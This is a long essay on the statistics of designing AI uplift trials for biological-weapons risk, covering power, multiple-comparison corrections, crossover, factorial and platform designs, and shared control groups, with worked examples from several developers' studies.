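If Hong and colleagues had split the 153 participants in their laboratory trial across four arms, their planned 90% chance of detecting the expected difference would have fallen to about 70%, even if the expected success rates had been right. At the 6.6% success rate they saw without AI, a trial would need more than 300 people per arm, or over 1,200 across four arms, to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

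### Ten people per arm

With ten people per arm, the formula gives 2.80 × √(2/10), or about 1.25 standard deviations. (The t-test, the usual test for small samples, raises this to about 1.3.) With a difference that large, nearly nine in ten people in the AI arm score above the control arm's average. If the standard deviation is 20 points, the difference is a 25-point gain.

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* lists 30 experts for Anthropic's three-group trial of Claude 3, or ten per group if the groups were equal. A trial of that size would miss a true gain of half a standard deviation about four times in five, so finding no significant uplift was weak reassurance. Several of Anthropic's later trials had groups of about the same size.

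A significant result from a trial this small is also misleading. An estimate must reach about 0.9 standard deviations to be significant, so if the true gain is 0.5, any significant estimate will be nearly double that or more. Statisticians call this the winner's curse, and *Principles and Guidelines* gives it as a reason to plan sample sizes cautiously. A developer that relies on the estimate will overestimate how much the model helps.

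### Correcting for several comparisons

Each test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false positive when there is no effect. With three independent tests, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%. Under the Bonferroni correction, each of three comparisons needs a p-value below 0.05 / 3, or 0.0167, so an estimate has to lie 2.39 standard errors from zero instead of 1.96. This takes a third more participants, which raises the four-arm total from 300 to 400. Testing all six pairs of arms would take about 460.

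Dunnett's test is slightly less strict than the Bonferroni correction. It applies when researchers compare several arms with one shared arm, for example three control arms with the AI arm. If the AI arm happens to get strong participants, all three differences will be too large. False positives therefore tend to occur together, and the chance of at least one is lower than the Bonferroni correction allows for. The significance threshold drops to about 2.35 standard errors, and the total falls from 400 people to about 390. Dunnett's test doesn't fit a chain of neighbouring comparisons (internet against closed-book, literature against internet, AI against literature), because no arm appears in all three.

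The same distinction affects how large each arm should be. When several arms share one comparison arm, enlarging that arm lets researchers detect smaller differences, because every contrast uses its average. The usual rule is to make the shared arm √k times as large as each of the others, where k is the number of other arms. In a trial with 150 participants and three other arms, the shared arm gets 55 people and the others get about 32 each. The smallest detectable difference is then 0.62 standard deviations, compared with 0.65 if all four arms were equal.

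Applying this rule to the chain makes things worse. With 55 people in the AI arm, the trial can still detect a gain of 0.62 from the model over the literature, but the other two steps compare arms of 32 people and can detect only differences of 0.70 or more. Each middle arm in a chain is used in two comparisons and each end arm in only one, so any extra people should go in the middle arms.

The rule does fit trials in which several models share an internet-only group. But in Anthropic's trial of Claude Mythos Preview, the shared group was the smallest, with six people, while the other two groups had 10 and 12. Splitting the same 28 people into a shared group of 12 and two groups of eight would have lowered the smallest detectable difference from about 1.4 standard deviations to 1.3.

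### Do planned questions need a correction?

OpenAI's 2024 study set off a dispute about the Bonferroni correction, because its accuracy result was significant only without it. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called the correction "needless and inappropriate". In his view, it guards against researchers who try many unrelated tests and report whichever one works, whereas OpenAI was asking one obvious question from the start, whether a language model makes people more accurate. Walsh (2024), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, also identifies the correction as the core of the criticism.

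Marcus is right that a single question planned in advance needs no correction for multiple comparisons, but he picked accuracy from OpenAI's five outcomes after the results were known. Some of his supporting arguments are also weaker than they look. He notes that experts with the model did better on all five tasks, and compares this to five coin flips all landing heads, a 1 in 32 chance. But the same 50 experts did all five tasks, so a few strong people in one group could have changed the results of several tasks at once. He also notes that four of 25 experts with the model reached a high score on one task, against one of 25 without it. A gap at least that large in the model's favour would arise by chance about 17% of the time. Reliably distinguishing 4% from 16% would take 95 people per arm.

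His proposed remedy is sound, though. He suggests repeating the study with more experts and one test registered in advance.

Whether to correct for multiple comparisons is harder to decide in trials with several access levels, because researchers may plan three contrasts and care about all of them. One argument against correcting is that each contrast answers a separate question. Nobody would ask three teams running separate trials to correct for one another's tests, so it seems odd to penalise one team for saving money by sharing an arm. An argument for correcting is that the shared arm links the contrasts' errors. If its participants score unusually high or low by chance, several contrasts can produce false findings at once.

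The better guide is how the results will lead to a decision:

- If a developer will add safeguards when any of the three contrasts is significant, it has three chances of a false alarm and should correct for them.
- If the internet-only contrast informs a decision about lone novices and the literature contrast a separate one about graduate researchers, each can reasonably keep the 5% threshold.
- If the developer will act only when every contrast is significant, the chance of a false alarm is already below 5% and a correction only makes real effects harder to find.

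Amazon's rule combined the first and third cases. A domain showed material uplift if at least one metric succeeded, so correcting across metrics made sense. But a metric succeeded only if it passed both the generative and the revisionist comparison, so there was no need to correct for making two comparisons.

### What the 0.005 threshold adds

*Principles and Guidelines* justifies its 0.005 threshold for new claims on the grounds that false positives in a young field set bad precedents. It allows looser thresholds for direct replications and for preregistered trials with more than 1,000 people per group.

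At 0.005, an estimate has to lie 2.81 standard errors from zero. Adding 0.84 for power gives 3.65 in place of 2.80:

(3.65 / 2.80)² = 1.70

The stricter threshold therefore requires about 70% more people for the same precision, so the two-arm trial of 150 would need about 255. The next table shows how the rules affect a trial with four equal arms that has to detect an effect of 0.46 standard deviations.

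| Rule | Standard errors from zero | People in four arms |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05, no correction | 1.96 | 300 |
| 0.05, Dunnett for three comparisons | 2.35 | 390 |
| 0.05, Bonferroni for three comparisons | 2.39 | 400 |
| 0.05, Bonferroni for six comparisons | 2.64 | 460 |
| 0.005, no correction | 2.81 | 510 |
| 0.005, Bonferroni for three comparisons | 3.14 | 610 |

The guidelines also suggest planning for an effect of 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations when a field has no better estimate. Detecting an effect of that size at the 0.005 threshold requires 167 to 296 people per arm, or roughly 670 to 1,180 for four arms. Few uplift studies are that large. Of the 16 that Paskov and colleagues discussed, three had more than 1,000 participants.

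If a team can't recruit more people, the stricter threshold lowers the trial's power instead. A trial with an 80% chance of detecting an effect at 0.05 has only a 50% chance at 0.005. That loss may be acceptable for a general scientific claim that other people will build on, but it seems too large for a decision about safeguards, because a trial that misses real uplift half the time could lead a developer to release a dangerous model.

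### A different rule from Los Alamos

Researchers at Los Alamos, a US government laboratory, reject this way of choosing a sample size. Their pilot, described in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, had ten participants, all employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory. Five could use the internet, and the other five could use both the internet and ChatGPT o1. Everyone attempted the same harmless three-day task, with up to two tries and brief help from an expert if they got stuck.

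| Outcome | Internet only | Internet and ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Finished on the first attempt | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Finished within two attempts | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Final test confirmed the product | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

With five people per arm, two groups must differ by at least four successes to reach significance in a two-sided exact test. The largest gap in the pilot was two. Detecting a difference between true success rates of 40% and 60%, the pilot's confirmed rates, would take about 95 people per arm. The researchers acknowledge that the pilot was too small for a significant result, and argue that formal hypothesis testing doesn't make sense for any uplift study because people differ too much in aptitude and motivation and success is too hard to measure. They would rather collect detailed observations of where people go wrong and how they use the model.

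Under their rule of thumb, the AI arm should have about as many people as one divided by the chance that the threat actor would give up on the AI after a recent failure. For a dedicated actor with a 1% chance of giving up, that is 1 / 0.01, or 100 people. Someone so persistent might try about 100 times, so a success that occurs once in 100 attempts matters, and the study should be large enough to see one.

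The rule usefully directs attention to rare successes, which an average can hide, but 100 people aren't quite enough for its purpose. If each has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. Raising it to 95% would take about 300 people. A persistent actor also learns from each failure, and 100 people making one or two attempts each can't reproduce that learning.

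A larger problem is that the rule doesn't specify the size of the control arm. One success among 100 people with AI and none among 100 without it can easily happen by chance. Researchers still need a comparison to attribute rare successes to the model, and the usual formula gives the number of participants it requires. Differences between people raise the standard deviation, which is a reason to recruit more of them, but they don't make the calculation meaningless.

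The researchers recommend a task that almost nobody in the control arm can finish, which reduces the sample size needed. Distinguishing completion rates of 0% and 20% takes about 32 people per arm, a third of the number needed to distinguish 40% and 60%. The risk is that hardly anyone in the AI arm finishes either, as happened in the larger laboratory trial.

### Money, hours and exposure

METR puts the cost of that laboratory trial at $1.9 million, which is about $12,400 per participant. At that rate, another arm of 76 would have cost about $940,000. The true figure would probably be lower, because the team would not have had to design the tasks or write the software again. But another arm would also have added some fixed costs. The two arms worked in separate rooms, so a third would have needed its own room or shift.

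The table estimates what one more arm of the usual size would have added to four trials.

| Trial | Extra people | Participant hours | Expert gradings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouton and colleagues | 12, in four teams | Up to 960 | 32 |
| OpenAI | 25 | Up to 125 | 250 |
| Amazon, all four domains | About 177 | About 1,060 | About 710 |
| Hong and colleagues | 76 | About 11,900 | None (laboratory tests instead) |

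(OpenAI's figure counts five answers per person, each scored by one expert and confirmed by another. Amazon's assumes a one-day arm and four experts per plan.)

Grading can be a large part of the work an extra arm requires. If each grading in Amazon's study took an hour, an extra arm would have taken specialists about 710 hours, two-thirds as long as the participants worked. Mouton and colleagues' extra arm would have taken up to 960 hours of participants' time but produced only four plans to grade.

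Pay depends on whom the trial recruits. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees used law students because practising lawyers were too expensive. McCaslin and colleagues note that practical constraints can lead organisations to use their own employees or to accept only people with security clearances. Employees make an extra arm easier to fill, but staff at an AI company may be more technically skilled than the threat actor. Far fewer people qualify if the trial requires clearances, so an extra arm is harder to fill.

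OpenAI says trials like its own are expensive because of participants' pay, software and security, and found that it could avoid little of this expense. Everyone in its study had to pass a criminal background check, sign a confidentiality agreement and be trained to handle sensitive information. The experts also worked under supervision. Each extra arm would have meant vetting 25 more people.

OpenAI also kept its study small to limit how many people learned about biological threats. Control participants add to that number too, since they spend hours researching the same hazardous questions online. OpenAI gave each task a different biological agent so that nobody could combine the answers into one weapon, but it still counted every participant as an added exposure. It expected that it would repeat the study and that other developers would run their own, so the number of people exposed would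 keep growing.

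## How can a small trial afford the comparisons it needs?

Researchers who can't recruit more participants, or don't want to expose more people to hazardous material, can still learn more from the participants they have. Most of the methods come from clinical research. Each relies on an assumption, and some of those assumptions hold better for drugs than for AI.

### Making some arms smaller

Suppose a trial has 150 people and four arms, but the decision depends mainly on how the AI arm compares with the internet-only arm. Equal arms would have 37 or 38 people each. Researchers could instead put 60 in each of those two arms and 15 in each of the other two, closed-book and literature. The table gives the smallest difference, in standard deviations, that each design has an 80% chance of detecting.

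| Comparison | Four equal arms | 60, 60, 15 and 15 |
|---|---|---|
| The two main arms | 0.65 | 0.51 |
| A main arm and a supporting arm | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| The two supporting arms | 0.65 | 1.02 |

The main contrast is now nearly as precise as in a two-arm trial, which could detect a difference of 0.46 standard deviations. This assumes that the supporting arms are only needed to detect large differences. In the invented trial, the closed-book, web, literature and AI arms average 10, 30, 36 and 54, with a standard deviation of 20. With 15 people in the closed-book arm, the trial has a 93% chance of detecting the 20-point gap between memory and web search. With 15 in the literature arm, it has an 88% chance of detecting the AI arm's 18-point lead over that arm, but only an 18% chance of detecting the 6 points that the library adds to the web. Researchers who want to know what the library adds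 need a full-sized literature arm.

### Using each person twice

In a crossover, every participant works under both conditions, half of them with AI first and half with AI second, and researchers compare each person's two scores. *Design, Analysis, and Reporting of Crossover Trials for Inclusion in a Meta-Analysis* gives two reasons why this takes fewer people. Everyone supplies a result for both conditions, which halves the number needed. One person's two scores also tend to differ less than two people's scores do, so there is less chance variation to see past. The second saving depends on r, the correlation between a person's two scores:

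people in the crossover = people in the two-arm trial × (1 − r) / 2

| Correlation | Share of the two-arm total | People needed to match 150 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 75 |
| 0.3 | 35% | 53 |
| 0.6 | 20% | 30 |
| 0.8 | 10% | 15 |

With a correlation of 0.6, a crossover needs a fifth as many people. The workload falls by less, because 30 people doing two tasks each still produce 60 pieces of work to supervise and grade.

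All this assumes that the first condition doesn't affect the second. *Measuring and reporting quality of life outcomes in clinical trials*, a review of cystic fibrosis research, says crossovers suit treatments whose effect doctors can switch on and off. Doctors usually leave a gap, called a washout period, so the first drug can leave the body, but a quarter of the trials reviewed in *Design issues in crossover trials involving patients with Parkinson's disease* had none. In an AI uplift trial, no gap would be long enough, because participants can't unlearn what they learned from the model.

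Suppose people score 30 with the internet and 48 with AI, but those who use AI first remember enough to score 38 when they go back to the internet. Their two scores differ by 10 points, while the other half's differ by 18. The trial reports an uplift of 14 when the true figure is 18. Web research can also teach people something that helps them in the AI task, and this pushes the estimate the other way:

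measured uplift = true uplift + (carry-over from the internet task − carry-over from the AI task) / 2

Ordinary practice raises everyone's second score, but this doesn't bias the comparison if some participants use AI first and others use it second, because the effect cancels out across the two orders. It doesn't cancel out if everyone works without AI first. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, the Amazon participants who later revised their plans with the model had all worked without AI first.

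The trial's own data are little help in checking for carry-over, because the check compares different people rather than each person with themselves. With 30 participants and a correlation of 0.6, researchers would have an 80% chance of detecting carry-over only if it reached about 37 points, twice the effect of AI. They could discard everyone's second score, but that would leave a two-arm trial with 15 people per arm. It makes more sense to simulate carry-over beforehand. *Efficiency Enhancement in Testing Treatment Efficacy Across Multiple Populations* does this for medical trials, comparing the power of crossover and ordinary two-arm analyses under no, moderate and heavy carry-over.

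Some critics of novice trials want to test experts in a crossover trial. Each expert would do one task with the internet alone and a different, equally hard task with the internet and AI, with half doing the AI task first. Researchers would also group the experts by degree and years of experience. The case for a crossover is stronger with experts than with novices. Experts are scarce and vary enormously, and a crossover removes differences in overall ability from the comparison. Experts also have less general knowledge to pick up from the model and carry into a later task without it.

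Differences among experts still matter in a crossover, contrary to what the critics suggest. A new postdoc and a professor may gain different amounts from AI, so the average gain depends on who takes part. The two tasks also have to be alike enough to compare, but different enough that solving one doesn't reveal how to solve the other. If each expert's specialism suits one task much better than the other, the correlation between their two scores falls and the crossover needs more people. Researchers should at least randomise which task comes with AI, as well as the order of the tasks.

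### Answering two questions with one sample

A factorial trial needs fewer participants because it uses each of them in two comparisons. Suppose all 150 participants have the internet, and researchers cross journals (yes or no) with AI (yes or no). They estimate AI's average effect by comparing the 75 people who have AI with the 75 who don't. Then they divide the same 150 people by journal access to estimate the average effect of journals. Getting the same precision from two separate two-arm trials would take 300 people, 150 in each.

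The saving depends on AI adding about the same amount with and without journals. In the invented scores for the graduate researcher, AI added 18 points without journals and 10 with them, so the average of 14 is wrong for both cases. With a standard deviation of 20, the trial would have only a 23% chance of detecting this 8-point difference (the interaction), so a nonsignificant interaction would not justify using the average for both.

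Researchers can report the two effects separately, but each estimate then rests on two groups of 37 or 38 people, which removes the factorial design's sample-size advantage. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends that researchers state explicitly when a trial is too small for subgroup analysis. A similar statement would help when a factorial trial is too small to estimate the two effects separately. A factorial trial is a good choice when both factors matter and a moderate interaction wouldn't change the decision.

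### Testing in a fixed order

Correcting for three comparisons adds about a third to the size of a four-arm trial. Researchers can avoid this by listing their contrasts in order before they see any data. They test the first at the usual 5% level, move to the next only if the result is significant, and stop at the first non-significant result. The overall chance of a false positive stays at or below 5%, because a false positive can occur only if the first listed contrast with no real effect tests as significant, which happens at most 5% of the time.

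Once one comparison fails, researchers can report the estimates for later ones only as exploratory. In the invented trial with equal arms, AI's 24-point gain over the internet is almost certain to pass, and its 18-point gain over the literature has a 97% chance. The literature's 6-point gain over the internet has only about a 26% chance, so it should be tested last. If researchers tested it first, they would have to stop there about three times in four, with the two large gains untested. The order is harder to choose when the comparison that matters most is also the most likely to fail. That comparison should usually still go first, because the others can't settle the decision.

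A trend test is another way to reduce the number of participants needed. It combines all the arms into one test of whether scores rise from the least access to the most. It is better suited to arms that differ in the amount of one thing, such as zero, two, five or ten hours of practice with the same model, when researchers expect more of it to keep helping. In a series running from closed-book to AI, a significant trend doesn't show that the model helped. Suppose the arms average 10, 30, 36 and 36, so that the model adds nothing to the library. With 150 people, the trend would still almost certainly be significant because the internet raised scores so much.

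### Closing an arm early

Researchers can also check results partway through and close an arm they no longer need. A closed-book arm is the obvious candidate. Once comparisons with it show that information improves performance on the task, researchers can give its remaining places to the main arms.

Each extra look at the data adds another chance of a false positive. Testing at the 5% level halfway through and again at the end raises the overall chance to about 8%. A common remedy is a threshold of about 3% at both looks. Closing an arm because it looks unpromising doesn't create false positives, but it can miss a real effect if the first half's results were unlucky.

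The method depends on getting results before all participants have been assigned. It could work for a five-hour written task with quick grading. It would have helped little in the eight-week laboratory trial, because Hong and colleagues assigned all 153 participants in a single batch.

When an arm closes, the best way to divide people among the remaining arms changes. *Evaluating the efficiency of platform trials relative to stand-alone trials*, which simulates trials of new antibacterial drugs, applies the square-root rule to the arms still open. With three drugs open, the control arm gets 1.73 times as many new patients as each drug, and with one open, the split is equal.

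### Pooling the subtasks

A trial that records several outcomes for each person can combine them. If researchers average scores on five equally variable tasks, and scores on any two have a correlation of 0.3, they need about 44% as many people to detect a given average effect as they would with one task. With a correlation of 0.6, they need 68%. Using five tasks doesn't cut the number of people needed to a fifth, because someone who is good at one task tends to be good at the others.

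Hong and colleagues also fitted a Bayesian model, which starts with a range of plausible effects and narrows it as data come in. The model estimated AI's effect separately for each of the five tasks but pulled the estimates towards a common average, most strongly for tasks with the least data. It also accounted for differences in participants' ability.

| Completing the core sequence | Ratio of success rates, AI to internet-only | 95% interval |
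|---|---|---|
| Raw counts | 0.79 | 0.24 to 2.62 |
| Bayesian model | 1.32 | 0.69 to 2.35 |

The upper bound of the raw interval is 11 times the lower bound, compared with only 3.4 times for the model's interval. The estimate also changed from a slight disadvantage for AI to a modest advantage, with a 78% probability that AI helped. Only nine people finished the core sequence, so the model's estimate relied on data from tasks such as growing cells, where many more people succeeded and the AI arm did better.

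Pooling the tasks is reasonable if AI affects them in similar ways. It may not have in this trial, since the models gave a lot of bad advice on assembling DNA in particular. Other versions of the analysis gave similar pooled estimates but different estimates for individual tasks, so the pooled estimate is more reliable than that for any single task. A future trial could register the statistical model in advance, which Hong and colleagues didn't do, and make the pooled effect its main outcome. But an attacker usually has to complete every step, and a good average across steps doesn't show that anyone could complete them all.

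### Borrowing old control groups

A small trial may be able to reuse controls from an earlier trial instead of recruiting new ones. With only six controls, the smallest difference Anthropic's trial of Claude Mythos Preview could detect was about 1.4 standard deviations. Adding the 11 controls from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 trial, who did a similar task, would have lowered this to about 1.06.

But the earlier controls had four days instead of three. If the extra day raised scores by 5 points, including those controls would increase the control average by about 3 points and lower the measured uplift by the same amount. Anthropic avoided this problem with Opus 4.5 by comparing each model only with its own control group.

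Researchers who reuse an earlier trial's control group can keep the time limit the same, but not the internet, where McCaslin and colleagues note that AI output is increasingly common. A practitioner interviewed by Paskov and colleagues warned that even the same participants would perform differently six months later because they would be more used to language models. If today's controls would score 6 points higher than the old ones, reusing the old ones overstates uplift by 6 points, however large the AI arm is.

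Adding a few new controls to check for drift reliably detects only large shifts. With 15 new controls and 75 old ones, a shift would have to be at least 0.79 standard deviations, or about 16 points. Giving the old controls less weight, for example by counting each as half a person, reduces the bias from drift but doesn't remove it.

Old controls do have one advantage when a model is compared with the tools of 2021, as in OpenAI's threshold. Researchers can no longer recruit people who have only those tools and have never used a chatbot, so a control group from 2021 would come closer to that baseline than any they could set up today, provided that the task and the grading stayed the same.

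### Regular trials of several models

Sharing a control group is much safer when all the arms run at the same time. This is a large part of the appeal of METR's proposal to run trials twice a year, each covering several models. Developers have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, which is too short for a long trial of each one.

The METR researcher who made the proposal thinks a lack of skilled staff is a bigger obstacle than a lack of money. The 2025 laboratory trial took four people more than a year, and most of its costs were fixed. AI companies could pool contributions for later trials, or government institutes could run them.

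He also argues that, once researchers have recruited participants, giving them another model is straightforward. That is true if everyone in one AI arm can use all the models, as in 2025. If each arm tests a single model, each needs its own participants, though the arms can share a control group. One plan in the antibacterial study needs 270 patients, with 45 for each of four drugs and 90 shared controls. Four separate trials with the same precision would need about 480.

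METR also suggests a continuous trial, which would recruit new participants as new models come out. Medical researchers call this a platform trial. *Designs for adding a treatment arm to an ongoing clinical trial* gives an example that adds a second treatment to a two-arm trial already under way. The plan has 274 patients in each of three groups and 100 extra controls, presumably so that the later treatment has enough controls who joined when its own patients did. An uplift trial would need controls recruited at the same time even more, because search tools change so fast.

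*Design Considerations for a Phase II Platform Trial in Major Depressive Disorder* cautions that the usual square-root rule for sizing a shared control group may no longer be best when arms are added and dropped during the trial. *Optimal allocation strategies in platform trials with continuous endpoints* compares that rule with equal groups and with splits tailored to when each arm starts and stops. The depression paper also notes that patients' response to a placebo depends on how likely they think they are to get one, which changes with the number of arms. Participants in an uplift trial know which arm they are in, but those without a model might still try less hard if most others have one.

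The proposal depends on developers being able to reverse a release. If a trial finds more uplift than expected, a company that hosts its own model can tighten the safeguards. METR acknowledges that this isn't possible once people have downloaded the model, so developers of open-weight models would need the evidence before release. Even for hosted models, running a trial every six months means accepting some extra risk for months.

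### Choosing arms on a fixed budget

With a fixed number of participants, researchers can choose the arms in this order:

1. Name the threat actor, the decision and the amount of uplift that would change it.
2. Pick the one contrast that bears on the decision, with a control arm that has the actor's resources.
3. Calculate how precise that contrast would be if everyone were in its two arms.
4. For each further arm, write down what it might show and what the developer would then do. Add it only if some result would change the decision and the arm is big enough to show that result.
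5. If no arm passes, run two arms and spend the effort on running them well.

Suppose the actor is a lone novice with public sources, and the developer will release a model without extra safeguards only if the trial rules out an uplift of 15 points, meaning that the whole 95% confidence interval lies below 15. The standard deviation is again 20.

With 40 participants, the trial compares 20 people who have the internet with 20 who also have AI. The margin of error is about 13 points either way. If the model adds nothing, the trial has about a two-in-three chance of ruling out a 15-point benefit. A closed-book arm could change the decision, because a null result means little on a task where information doesn't help. But it fails the fourth step, because moving eight people into it would cut the chance of ruling out a 15-point benefit to little more than half, and an arm that small would miss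 a 20-point benefit from the internet more than a third of the time.

Testing everyone's ability before the trial would help more, and it requires only one more short task per person. If scores on this test correlate at 0.6 with the final scores, adjusting for them shrinks the margin of error by a fifth, to about 10 points, and raises the chance of ruling out 15 points to about 83%. Researchers can also assign people at random within groups of similar skill, which *Principles and Guidelines* recommends for trials with fewer than 500 participants. A trial of 40 is also small enough to observe closely, and *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* recommends recording as much about each participant's background as ethics rules allow.

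With 200 participants, two arms of 100 have a margin of error under 6 points. Even if the model truly adds 5 points, the trial will rule out 15 about 94% of the time. The trial can now also include a closed-book arm. Moving ten people into it from each main arm lowers the 94% only to 92%, and an arm of 20 has a 98% chance of detecting a 20-point benefit from the internet. If it detects none, the developer shouldn't release the model on the basis of a null result. A literature arm still fails the fourth step, because this novice has no access to journals and no result from that arm would change the decision.

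That changes if the actor is a graduate researcher who may or may not have journal access. The developer then needs to estimate uplift both with and without journals, because the two results could lead to different decisions. Splitting the 200 people into four groups of 50 gives each estimate a margin of error of about 8 points. If the model truly adds 5 points in either case, each comparison has only about a 70% chance of ruling out an uplift of 15 points. Before splitting the participants this way, the developer should try to find out whether such researchers usually have journal access, since a clear answer would allow all 200 people to be used in a single comparison.
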